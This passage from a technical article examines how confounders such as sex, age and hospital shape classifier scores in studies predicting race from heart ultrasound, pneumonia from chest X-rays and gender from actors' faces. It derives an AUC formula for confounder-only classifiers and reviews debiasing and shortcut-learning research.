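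The figure of 0.62 matches only the results of the single-view networks. The combination of four views reached 0.71 for White patients, so it either used something that the diagnoses do not capture or detected illness in more detail than they do. The second explanation is quite possible, because a record shows whether a patient has heart failure, but a video can show how severe it is, and severity may also differ between race groups.

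### What the team concluded

Duffy and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends heavily on how the training set is assembled, and that the networks' performance "could be mostly attributable to bias in training data". Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, that their experiments suggest race prediction results from shortcuts through known confounders. The sweeps support the first conclusion well. The stronger claim is plausible for the four-chamber view at Cedars-Sinai, where little was left to explain once age was matched, but the team did not run sweeps on the combined views or report any on the Stanford data, where the race scores were higher.

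They acknowledge several limits:

- The data came from only two hospitals, and both mostly used the same make and model of ultrasound machine. That may have helped the networks carry over from one to the other.
- The patients were people whose doctors had ordered a heart scan. They had access to care and were often ill, and both of these things are related to race, age and sex.
- Other confounders remained, though the team adds that race prediction was poor even so.
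- Other kinds of image may behave differently. The team could not check, because earlier studies of race prediction had not released the demographic data that this would require.

Only a subset of the videos is public, so anyone who wants to rerun the sweeps on the full data needs ethics approval and an agreement with the hospitals.

The essay *Non-Causal Inference*, whose author describes the experiments as the work of "our research group", explains that they grew out of a suspicion that networks may be using sickness and age to predict race, because Black patients in large hospital databases tend to be sicker and older than others. At Cedars-Sinai, 12 of the 17 conditions were more common among Black patients than among White patients, which fits the claim about sickness. But the Black patients were younger, so a network that used age would have had to treat youth as a sign that a patient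 was Black.

The essay also describes a test that needs no skewed training sets. Another group trained a network to detect cirrhosis, a liver disease, from ECGs. The essay's author suspected that it was really detecting ascites, abdominal fluid that often comes with severe cirrhosis and weakens the ECG signal. The research group found that its own cirrhosis network did much worse on patients without ascites, and that a network trained to detect ascites was at least as good at finding cirrhosis. A similar test for race would measure how well an age network separates White from non-White patients.

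The essay also argues that an AUC of 0.99 for race must come from shortcuts, because people do not report their race consistently. This argument is weaker, since random errors in the labels limit every classifier, including one that relies on shortcuts. Such a high score more likely means that the labels in that data set are consistent, or that the errors are linked to the images.

### Later work

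David Ouyang, the corresponding author of the 2022 article, later studied with a different team how the choice of patients affects disease detection. *Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening* (Vrudhula, Stern and colleagues, 2024) used about 1.3 million ECGs from Cedars-Sinai to detect cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of misfolded protein in the heart. The team kept the network the same and varied the choice of cases and controls. When all the controls had a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly, the AUC was 0.767 on test data selected in the same way, but 0.467 on the hospital's general patients. The network had probably learned to recognise the controls' weak hearts, which most people without amyloidosis do not have.

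Matching on age and sex made much less difference. On the general patients, the AUC was 0.702 without matching and 0.698 with it, even though the amyloidosis patients were on average seven years older and more often male (70%, compared with 54%). So a confounder that is detectable and clearly linked to the target does not always contribute much to the score.

Ouyang returned to predicting age in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Age from Echocardiography* (Ambrosy, Bhatt and Ouyang, 2025), which treats the age a network predicts from a heart ultrasound as a marker for cardiovascular disease.

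*Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) found the same order of difficulty in chest CT as the ultrasound experiment, with a general-purpose model's features predicting sex and age better than race. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays and skewed the test data, not the training data. From one end of the skew to the other, the AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 when they skewed sex and to 0.85 when they skewed age. This measures how much a trained classifier relies on the confounder, so it does not replicate the ultrasound sweeps.

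The closest independent check on the heart itself comes from MRI. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) paired 218 Black participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 218 White participants of the same sex and nearly the same age. A network still told the two groups apart with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance, and neither sex nor age can explain that result.

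Most of the information lay outside the heart. Accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91% when they blurred the heart and left the rest. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network highlighted the heart in only 6% of the images, other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and image artefacts in 50%. Some of these artefacts are faint echoes of the skin and fat layers. The matching did not include body mass index, which was higher on average among the Black participants (28.6, compared with 26.9).

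The weak race scores in ultrasound fit this result, because an ultrasound video shows mostly the heart and little of the body around it. The heart may still be somewhat informative, since a network that received only the experts' outlines of the heart chambers reached 74%. But the outlines kept their place in the full frame, so the network may have used the heart's position in the chest, which cropping removes.

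## Why performance levels off at the confounder's own score

As Duffy and colleagues increased the confounder strength b in their heart-ultrasound experiments, the AUC for race rose to about 0.84 with sex as the confounder and about 0.85 with age. Their networks predicted sex and age with roughly the same AUCs. A network that detected only sex would reach the same limit when predicting race, and counting pairs of patients shows why.

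### A classifier that detects only sex

Suppose a network tends to score men higher than women, with an AUC of A, meaning that a random man has a higher score than a random woman with probability A. Researchers use these scores to predict who is White. In the test data, men make up a share p1 of the White patients and a share p0 of the non-White patients.

The AUC for race is the probability that a random White patient scores higher than a random non-White patient. With A = 0.84, p1 = 0.8 and p0 = 0.2, the pairs are:

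| White patient | Non-White patient | Share of pairs | Chance that the White patient scores higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.5376 |
| Woman | Man | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |
| Man | Man | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Woman | Woman | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The products add up to an AUC of 0.704. When both patients in a pair are the same sex, the network has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly, because it detects nothing that distinguishes them by race.

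In general, a White man meets a non-White woman in p1(1 − p0) of the pairs, and a White woman meets a non-White man in (1 − p1)p0 of them. If every pair were a coin toss, the AUC would be 0.5. The first kind of pair adds A − 0.5 to that for each unit of its share, and the second kind subtracts the same amount. The difference between the two shares is p1(1 − p0) − (1 − p1)p0, which simplifies to p1 − p0, so:

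**AUC for race = 0.5 + (p1 − p0)(A − 0.5)**

With A = 0.84, the formula gives these scores:

| Test data | Men among White patients | Men among non-White patients | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, b = 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 0.296 |
| Matched, b = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Unaltered, Cedars-Sinai | 58.5% | 54.1% | 0.515 |
| b = 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 0.704 |
| b = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.84 |

For a test set with strength b, p1 − p0 is 2b − 1. The score therefore rises in a straight line as b increases, and stops at A because b cannot go above 1.

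The 54.1% figure covers Black patients only. The Cedars-Sinai result stays between 0.51 and 0.52 if Asian patients are added or if patients are counted instead of recordings. The network trained on unmatched data reached 0.59 for White patients. For sex alone to produce that score, the groups' shares of men would have to differ by about 26 percentage points.

The derivation assumes that, among patients of the same sex, the score does not depend on race. The images may contain some information about race itself, which would raise the AUC. An illness could also enlarge the hearts of non-White women so that the network mistakes more of them for men, which would lower the AUC. The assumption is doubtful when age is the confounder, because the race groups may still differ in age on each side of a cut at 65.

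### Race as a faulty label for sex

The same formula appears in research on training data with wrong labels. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) consider two sets of examples, one labelled positive and one labelled negative, each actually a mixture of both classes. Their result for the AUC reduces to the formula above if p1 and p0 are replaced by the shares of true positives in the two sets. They assume that true positives look the same in both sets, which here means assuming that White men's hearts look like other men's.

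If we read White as "man" and non-White as "woman", the race labels in a training set with b = 0.8 are sex labels that are wrong for 20% of patients.

A network can learn well from such labels. Charoenphakdee and colleagues credit Menon and colleagues (2015) with first showing that the ranking with the best AUC on the faulty labels also has the best AUC on the correct ones. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) adds that this works even if the proportions in the mixtures are unknown. So a network trained to predict race at b = 0.8 could, with enough data, detect sex as well as one trained on sex labels.

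In practice it may fall short, because training minimises a loss, a penalty for wrong scores, as a stand-in for the AUC. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the best ranking stays the same for symmetric losses, where the penalties for a score and for its opposite always add up to the same number. Other losses may lead to a different ranking, and did significantly worse in their experiments with faulty labels. Duffy and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is not symmetric, so in the middle of their sweeps the networks may have detected sex with an AUC below 0.84. A sex-only network's race score would then lie below the straight line.

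*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers the harder case in which the chance of a wrong label varies between examples. The simple formula no longer holds in this case, which arises if some men's hearts look more typical of White patients than other men's do.

### What the ultrasound test data must have looked like

Both p1 and p0 are shares in the test data. The training data affect A by changing what a network detects, but they do not appear in the formula.

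At b = 1, all the White patients in Duffy and colleagues' training set were men and all the others were women, so a network trained on it would mostly learn to detect sex. On the hospital's unaltered test data, a network that detected only sex would score about 0.51 for race. Information about race in the videos might raise that score a little, but even the network trained on the hospital's natural mix of patients reached only 0.59. The reported score of about 0.84 therefore implies that the test data were skewed too, with nearly all of the White patients men and nearly all of the others women.

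This is an inference, because the article's main text describes how the team altered the training data but not which patients they used to test the networks in the sweeps. But the methods section says that the team "subsetted the whole dataset" to form the simplified cohorts, which suggests that the test patients went through the same selection. The article refers readers to its supplement for the make-up of the subsets. The preprint by Duffy and colleagues refers them to two tables, but those describe only the full cohorts of the two hospitals.

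The end points of the sweep fit two test designs. The team may have tested each network on data with the same b as its training data, in which case a sex detector's score would rise in a straight line as b increased. Or they may have tested all the networks on one highly skewed set, in which case a network would score close to 0.84 as soon as it relied mainly on sex, and the curve would flatten well before b = 1.

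In an ordinary hospital, a network trained at b = 1 would be nearly useless for predicting race, because the rule it learned would barely apply to the hospital's patients. A skewed training set would therefore not produce a score of 0.84 there.

### A check with hospitals as the confounder

The formula can be tested on real data from a study of pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the test X-rays from each, so A is practically 1.

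Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without. The difference between these shares is 0.714, so the formula gives an AUC of 0.5 + 0.714 × 0.5, or 0.857. When Zech and colleagues ranked the test X-rays by hospital alone, ignoring the images, the AUC was 0.861. The two AUCs need not agree exactly, because the shares come from the full data and the 0.861 comes from the test set.

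By the same formula, a confounder that is easy to detect may still barely help predict the target. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%). Zech and colleagues warn that such differences may confound predictions. But about 93% of these X-rays came from the wards, including about 94% of those with pneumonia and 92% of those without. As with sex at Cedars-Sinai, the confounder was almost equally common in both target groups, so knowing only the department would give an AUC of about 0.51.

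Zech and colleagues also ran a sweep of their own. They built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They tested each network on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone (formula) | Measured AUC |
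|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 |

All five networks scored well above what they could have reached by detecting the hospital alone, because pneumonia is visible in an X-ray. The formula assumes a network that detects only the confounder, but the count of pairs still works if it also accounts for the visible signs of pneumonia.

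In the two most skewed cohorts, about 47% of pairs made up of one patient with pneumonia and one without come from the same hospital. The network can rank the patients in those pairs only by looking for pneumonia, and it ranks them correctly about 74% of the time, judging by the balanced cohort. In another 52% of pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from the hospital with the high rate, and the network is almost certain to be right. The remaining pairs make up less than 1%, and it gets nearly all of them wrong. Together, these figures give an expected score of about 0.87, between the two measured scores of 0.849 and 0.899.

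None of the gain carried over to a third set of hospitals, in Indiana. The network trained on the balanced cohort had an AUC of 0.732 there, and those trained on the two most skewed cohorts had AUCs of 0.641 and 0.683.

### Adding a second source of information

Performance on heart ultrasound could exceed its limit in the same way. At b = 1, the network has to separate White men from non-White women, so any visible sign of race would help it, in addition to the signs of sex. How much it would help depends on how strong the sign is and how much it overlaps with the signs of sex.

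Suppose that a signal follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in both groups. Its separation, d, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, the difference between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Solving for d gives:

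**d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)**

If two such signals are independent within each group, the best way to combine them is a weighted sum, and the squared separations add up, like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

**d² = d₁² + d₂²**

An AUC of 0.84 for sex corresponds to a separation of 1.41, and 0.57 for race to one of 0.25. Together they give √(1.98 + 0.06), or 1.43, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.844. The weak signal almost disappears, because squaring shrinks a small separation far more than a large one. Stronger race signals have more effect:

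| AUC from the race signal alone | AUC when combined with a sex signal of 0.84 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.840 |
| 0.57 | 0.844 |
| 0.60 | 0.848 |
| 0.70 | 0.870 |
| 0.80 | 0.904 |
| 0.90 | 0.948 |

A signal adds less to a prediction when it overlaps with one already in use. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) describes two cases of combining a diagnostic marker with a covariate, a further characteristic such as age. The covariate has a separation of 1.5 in both cases, or an AUC of 0.856. In the first case, the marker is weak (a separation of 0.5, or an AUC of 0.64) and almost unrelated to the covariate, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. In the second, the marker is as strong as the covariate, but the correlation is 0.9. The combined AUC is 0.862 in both cases. If the strong marker were independent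 of the covariate, the combined AUC would be 0.933.

A small rise can therefore mean that the second signal is weak, or that it is strong but mostly repeats the first.

### Reading the flat reverse sweeps

In the reverse sweeps, the scores for sex and age barely changed as their link with race grew stronger. Duffy and colleagues' conclusion that race adds little or no signal holds for predicting sex, but it does not mean that the videos contain no information about race. The race signal of 0.57 that they measured with sex matched would raise the score for sex by only about 0.004, even at b = 1.

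The sweeps are not precise enough to detect such a change. At b = 1, predicting race and predicting sex are the same task, so their scores should match, but the race sweep approached 0.84 and the sex sweep peaked at 0.83. The corresponding figures for age are 0.85 and 0.84. Rounding or chance could explain a gap of 0.01. An independent race signal with an AUC of 0.61 would also raise the score for sex by only 0.01, from 0.84 to 0.85.

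The reported ranges are compatible with even stronger race signals. If the sex score rose from 0.81 in the matched set to 0.83 at b = 1, an independent race signal of about 0.65 could explain it. A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 in the age sweep would fit a signal of about 0.70. These figures only illustrate how strong a race signal can be when the curve is nearly flat. They are not estimates of the actual signal, because the scores may have moved for other reasons and the article's text gives the ranges without the score at each b.

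A flat curve is evidence against a strong race signal. If race were as easy to detect in these videos as in chest X-rays, where classifiers have reached AUCs above 0.9, the score for sex should have risen to about 0.95, unless the signs of race and sex overlapped heavily. The matched set provides more direct evidence about weak signals, and its AUC of 0.57 is above chance, though age and illness may have contributed to it.

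### Comparing patients of the same sex

Statisticians who evaluate medical tests can remove a confounder's contribution without rebuilding the test set. Janes and Pepe give the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have more PSA. If researchers pool men of all ages, PSA looks better at detecting cancer than it is, because some of its apparent accuracy comes from age.

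Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, define the adjusted AUC as the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it who has the same covariate value. For a classifier that predicts race, with sex as the confounder, this means using only pairs of two men or two women. A classifier that detects only sex then scores 0.5, however skewed the test data are. The method needs some patients in every combination of race and sex, so it can't be used at b = 1, where every pair has one man and one woman.

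Pooling data from different centres can also make a test look less accurate than it is. Janes and colleagues simulate a marker that is equally accurate at two medical centres but has higher values at one of them. When 36% of patients at one centre and 83% at the other have the disease, pooling overstates the marker's accuracy. When 50% of patients at both centres have it, pooling understates the accuracy, because the difference between the centres is then unrelated to disease and only adds noise.

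A test set matched on sex has the second problem if the network's scores still depend on sex. Suppose heart videos contained an independent race signal with an AUC of 0.70, and researchers trained a network at b = 1. The best weighting for that training set would rely mostly on sex, so on matched test data the network would have an AUC of only 0.58 for race, and 0.60 in same-sex pairs. A network trained on matched data could reach 0.70.

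The adjustment recovers only a little of the loss here because most of the loss comes from the weighting the network learned. A low score on balanced test data therefore shows that this network uses little information about race, but the images may contain more. To measure how much they contain, researchers have to match the training data as well.

Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that matching makes it much harder to estimate how much a marker adds to the covariates used for matching. For example, a test set with equal shares of men in both race groups can show whether a network predicts race without help from sex, but it can't directly show how much the video would improve a prediction based on a patient's recorded sex in a hospital where sex and race are linked.

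## Gender prediction from faces when age is skewed

Four years before the heart-ultrasound experiments, researchers studied gender prediction from photographs of faces, with age as the skewed confounder. Neural networks can detect both gender and age in faces, but they detect race only weakly in ultrasound videos. The face experiments therefore show what a network learns when the target and the confounder are both easy to detect.

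### Two skewed sets of actors

*Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) used photographs from popular actors' profiles on the film website IMDb. The women in these photographs tend to be younger than the men. Many labels are wrong, because a picture on an actor's profile may show a co-star. The researchers compared the labels of 150,000 images with estimates from Microsoft's face software and kept the 60,000 where the gender matched and the ages were within ten years of each other. A network trained on the uncleaned images classified gender with 75% accuracy, and one trained on the cleaned images reached 99%. Part of that gain must come from the test images, because the same cleaning removed their wrong labels too.

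The team then drew two training sets from the cleaned images:

- EB1 ("extreme bias 1") has women aged 30 or under and men aged 40 or over.
- EB2 has women aged 40 or over and men aged 30 or under.

In both sets b = 1. A network can classify every face in EB1 correctly by labelling young faces female and older faces male, and every face in EB2 by doing the opposite. Both sets omit the ages in between to widen the gap. The paper is inconsistent about the age limits, since a caption puts the young group under 35 and the old group above 45. It doesn't give the size of either set.

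Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, rebuilt both sets from 112,340 cleaned IMDb images. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied chest X-ray models.)

| Set | Women | Men | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB1 | 0–29 | 40 and over | 36,004 |
| EB2 | 40 and over | 0–29 | 16,800 |
| Test | 0–29, 40 and over | 0–29, 40 and over | 13,129 |

EB2 is less than half the size of EB1 because older women and younger men are rarer in the data.

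Alvi and colleagues tested their networks on images with equal numbers of men and women in every age category. The ordinary network was 70% accurate after training on EB1 and 62% after EB2. A network that detected only age would have scored 50%, so both had learned something about gender, but far less than the network that reached 99% on the cleaned data. The network trained on EB1 often labelled older women male and young men female. Making the networks unlearn age raised accuracy to 86% for EB1 and 82% for EB2.

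### How a network unlearns age

The method trains two classifiers on the same features, one for gender and one for age, and alters the features until the age classifier fails.

1. Start with a network that researchers have already trained to recognise faces. Its last layers turn each image into a list of 4,096 features.
2. Attach a gender classifier and an age classifier to these features.
3. Hold the features fixed and train the age classifier until it predicts age as well as it can.
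4. Hold the age classifier fixed. Adjust the features and the gender classifier so that gender predictions improve and the age classifier's output moves towards equal probabilities for all age categories.
5. Go back to step 3, because a retrained age classifier may find traces of age that the old one missed.

Step 4 minimises the gender loss plus α times a "confusion loss", with α = 0.1. If the age classifier gives probability p₁ to the first of n age categories, p₂ to the second and so on, the confusion loss is

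**−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)**

With two categories, the loss is 0.69 when the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, and 2.31 when it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of which category is correct. Rewarding wrong answers instead would work poorly, because a two-way age classifier that is always wrong reveals the age as reliably as one that is always right.

Researchers can check how much information remains in the finished features by training a new classifier on them. In a separate experiment without the extreme skew, Alvi and colleagues trained a gender network to unlearn age, ancestral origin and head pose together. The accuracy of predicting age from its features fell from 70% to 12%, where chance is 8%, while gender accuracy stayed at 99%. So a network doesn't need to detect age to recognise gender in these photographs.

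It is less clear why the method works on EB1 and EB2. If age group and gender coincide in the data, features that carry no information about age group can carry none about gender either. A gender label in two equal groups holds one bit of information. Once all information about a two-way age split is removed, features can retain at most 0.72 bits of it at b = 0.8, 0.47 at b = 0.9, 0.29 at b = 0.95 and nothing at b = 1. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) derives an upper bound of this kind for every removal method. In its experiments, leading methods became ineffective when the protected attribute strongly predicted the target. *SABAF* (2023) calls this a "breaking point" that all existing methods have.

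The improvement to 86% and 82% must therefore have another source. The unlearning may have been incomplete, leaving enough features to predict gender. Or the age classifier may have learned from other photographs, including some of young men and older women. Alvi and colleagues' method allows a separate dataset for the confounder, but they don't specify which images they used to unlearn age in this experiment. Such extra images would have given the second network information that the ordinary one lacked. The 2023 paper on bounds also suggests using outside data to relax its limit.

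### Scores on reversed faces

Kim and colleagues also tested each network on the opposite training set. A network trained on young women and older men had to classify older women and young men.

Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, later added two methods to the comparison. The first, EnD, pulls together the features of faces that share a gender but differ in age, and pushes apart those of faces that share an age. The second, U-EnD, needs no age labels. It trains an ordinary network, sorts that network's features into clusters and uses the clusters in place of age. These are the accuracies for gender, in per cent:

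| Method | Trained on EB1, tested on EB2 | Trained on EB1, mixed test set | Trained on EB2, tested on EB1 | Trained on EB2, mixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 59.86 | 84.42 | 57.84 | 69.75 |
| Method of Alvi and colleagues | 63.74 | 85.56 | 57.33 | 69.90 |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 68.00 | 86.66 | 64.18 | 74.50 |
| EnD | 65.49 | 87.15 | 69.40 | 78.19 |
| U-EnD | 81.32 | 90.98 | 78.10 | 83.03 |

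The first three rows come from Kim and colleagues, and Barbano and colleagues copied them. The figures 59.86% and 57.84% therefore appear in two papers but come from one set of experiments.

Kim and colleagues compare such scores with the 50% expected from random guessing. But a network that detected only age would score 0% on a reversed set, because the training data linked each person's age to the opposite gender. The ordinary network trained on EB1 predicted the person's actual gender for about 60% of the reversed faces and the gender linked to their age for about 40%.

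Unlearning age helped much less when Kim and colleagues re-implemented the method of Alvi and colleagues. Accuracy on the mixed test set rose by 1.1 points for EB1 and 0.2 for EB2, compared with 16 and 20 points in the original 2018 report. The large gains evidently depend on details of the set-up, perhaps including the images used to unlearn age.

U-EnD did best without any age labels, but Barbano and colleagues assume that researchers have an unbiased validation set for choosing the method's settings. For EB1, that set would have to include older women and young men, who are missing from the training data.

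### Why the ordinary network's scores differ between papers

The ordinary network trained on EB1 scored 70% in the first paper and 84% in the second, though both papers describe their test data as unbiased. When trained on EB2, it scored 62% and 70%. In the second paper, most of the gap between the EB1 and EB2 scores seems to come from the mix of faces in the test data.

Alvi and colleagues balanced their test set by gender within each age category. Kim and colleagues instead set aside 20% of the cleaned images and kept the young and old faces among them, so their test set should have about the same mix as EB1 and EB2 together, in which 68% of the images are young women or older men. This mix favours a network trained on EB1.

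On that assumption, the published scores imply how accurate each network was on faces that fit its training pattern. For EB1, 68% of the test images fit the pattern and 32% reverse it. If the network classifies 59.86% of the reversed images correctly, it must classify about 96% of the others correctly to reach 84.42% overall. For EB2, the same calculation gives 95%.

| Training set | Faces that fit the pattern (estimate) | Reversed faces | Half of each (estimate) |
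|---|---|---|---|
| EB1 | 96% | 60% | 78% |
| EB2 | 95% | 58% | 77% |

The two networks were thus about equally dependent on age, even though their scores on the mixed test set were 15 points apart.

The estimates of 78% and 77% are still higher than the 70% and 62% that Alvi and colleagues measured. Alvi and colleagues started with a network trained on faces and kept its first five layers fixed, while Kim and colleagues started with ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Alvi and colleagues' balanced test set may also include people in their thirties, who are missing from the training data. Kim and colleagues set aside individual images for testing rather than all the images of a person. The original collection has about 23 images per celebrity, so the same actor could appear in both training and test data, which would make faces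 that fit the pattern easier to classify.

### Predicting age when gender is skewed

The teams also tested the reverse case, predicting age when gender was skewed. Alvi and colleagues trained an age classifier on the cleaned IMDb data with their natural, milder skew. They divided age into categories of five years or more and counted a prediction as correct if it was at most one category off. On gender-balanced test data, the ordinary network was 78.9% accurate but tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. Unlearning gender brought the predicted age distributions of men and women closer together but lowered accuracy slightly, to 78.1%. A confounder can therefore shift a network's errors while hardly changing its overall accuracy.

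Kim and colleagues used EB1 and EB2 for the same task, and Barbano and colleagues again added their own methods. The accuracies for age on reversed faces were as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Trained on EB1, tested on EB2 | Trained on EB2, tested on EB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.30 | 48.91 |
| Method of Alvi and colleagues | 66.80 | 64.16 |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 65.27 | 62.18 |
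| EnD | 76.04 | 74.25 |
| U-EnD | 80.41 | 70.82 |

The age and gender tasks cannot have been set up alike, so their accuracies of 54.30% and 59.86% don't show that gender is easier to predict. If the age labels were only "young" and "old", they would divide EB1 in exactly the same way as the gender labels, and the two tasks would produce the same network. Its accuracy for age on the reversed set would then be 100% minus 59.86%, or about 40%. The reported 54.30% suggests narrower age categories, in which case the two scores aren't on the same scale.

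The methods can still be compared within each task. Alvi and colleagues' method added 12 to 15 points on reversed faces when the network had to unlearn gender, but at most 4 when it had to unlearn age. Kim and colleagues point out that age and gender aren't fully independent features of a face, so removing one can damage the other.

### When several attributes fit the labels

Gender and age both fit the labels in EB1 perfectly, so a network could learn either. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested the same ambiguity with more attributes, using UTKFace, a collection of 33,488 face images labelled by age, gender and ethnicity.

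They reduced each attribute to two categories and kept only the training images in which all three attributes changed together. For example, one class might contain young White women and the other older Black men. The labels "0" and "1" then fit age, gender and ethnicity equally well. After training, they tested the network on every combination of the attributes and scored its answers against each attribute separately. A network that used only ethnicity would score 100% for ethnicity and 50% for the other two.

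The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order was the same for a plain network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. It was also the same over ten runs from different random starting points. When the team left ethnicity out of the set of matched attributes, the networks relied most on gender.

No single attribute dominated, and the three together did not account for the networks' perfect scores on images that followed the training pattern. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled cue. The order of the attributes may depend on how the team divided age, since adjacent age groups are harder to tell apart than children and pensioners.

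Their explanation is that networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits. They tested this on drawings of shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. For each attribute, they looked for the smallest network that could fit the training labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Networks trained on drawings in which all four attributes matched relied overwhelmingly on colour. The paper attributes the result for ethnicity to skin colour, but this is a plausible guess because it reports no such measurement for faces.

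The gender-before-age order agrees with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, but less well with the earlier study by Alvi and colleagues. If their network, trained on EB1, correctly classified 96% of the faces that fit EB1's pattern, its 70% accuracy on balanced data implies about 44% on faces that reverse the pattern, where it would have followed age more often than gender. People in their thirties complicate this estimate, but it suggests that the order does not hold for every network and dataset.

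### Predictive features and easy features

In these tests, all the attributes predicted the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) also varied how well each feature predicted the label. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

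They generated artificial data with two features. The "core" feature predicted the correct class 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature did so 90% of the time or less. They spread both over 100 input numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor than the core feature. After training a network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features' values. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1.

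When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If it was available enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. One network illustrated in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and additional layers increased it. The same effect appeared in pictures of a circle and a square, where ResNet-18 favoured the larger object even when that object's colour predicted the class less reliably.

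For a very wide two-layer network with ReLU activations, and under several simplifying assumptions, they prove that the feature with the larger product of a and μ has more influence. Here a is the factor that multiplies the feature, and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84, so the weaker feature has more influence if its factor is more than about 1.5 times as large. If the weaker feature were right only 60% of the time, its factor would have to be about five times as large.

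They also trained ResNet-18 to predict whether raters had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive", with smiling as the second attribute. As they strengthened the link between the two attributes in the training data, accuracy rose on faces where the attributes agreed and fell on faces where they conflicted. Both changes were larger than an optimal classifier's would be.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extended the measure of availability to ordinary photographs. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in celebrity faces, where most blond people are women. They measured availability by how closely a set of labels matched the patterns a network learns fastest. The labels the network had in effect learned were more available than the true ones, as the 2023 theory predicts. This support is weaker than it seems because the team identified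 those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

### Confounder strength and counterexamples

A confounder that correlates more strongly with the target predicts it better, so networks should rely on it more. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns the confounder faster than the target at the start of training when βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the confounding and target features. If α is the share of training images in which the two features agree, 2α − 1 is their correlation, just as 2b − 1 was for race and sex. The confounding feature would then need to be more than about 1.1 times as strong as the target feature at 95% agreement, and more than five times as strong at 60%.

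*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a target that depends on a combination of two inputs, with a simple linear feature as the confounder. It proves that the confounder dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Gender in a photograph is evidently easier to learn than such a target, since the ordinary network trained on EB1 still predicted gender correctly for about 60% of reversed faces.

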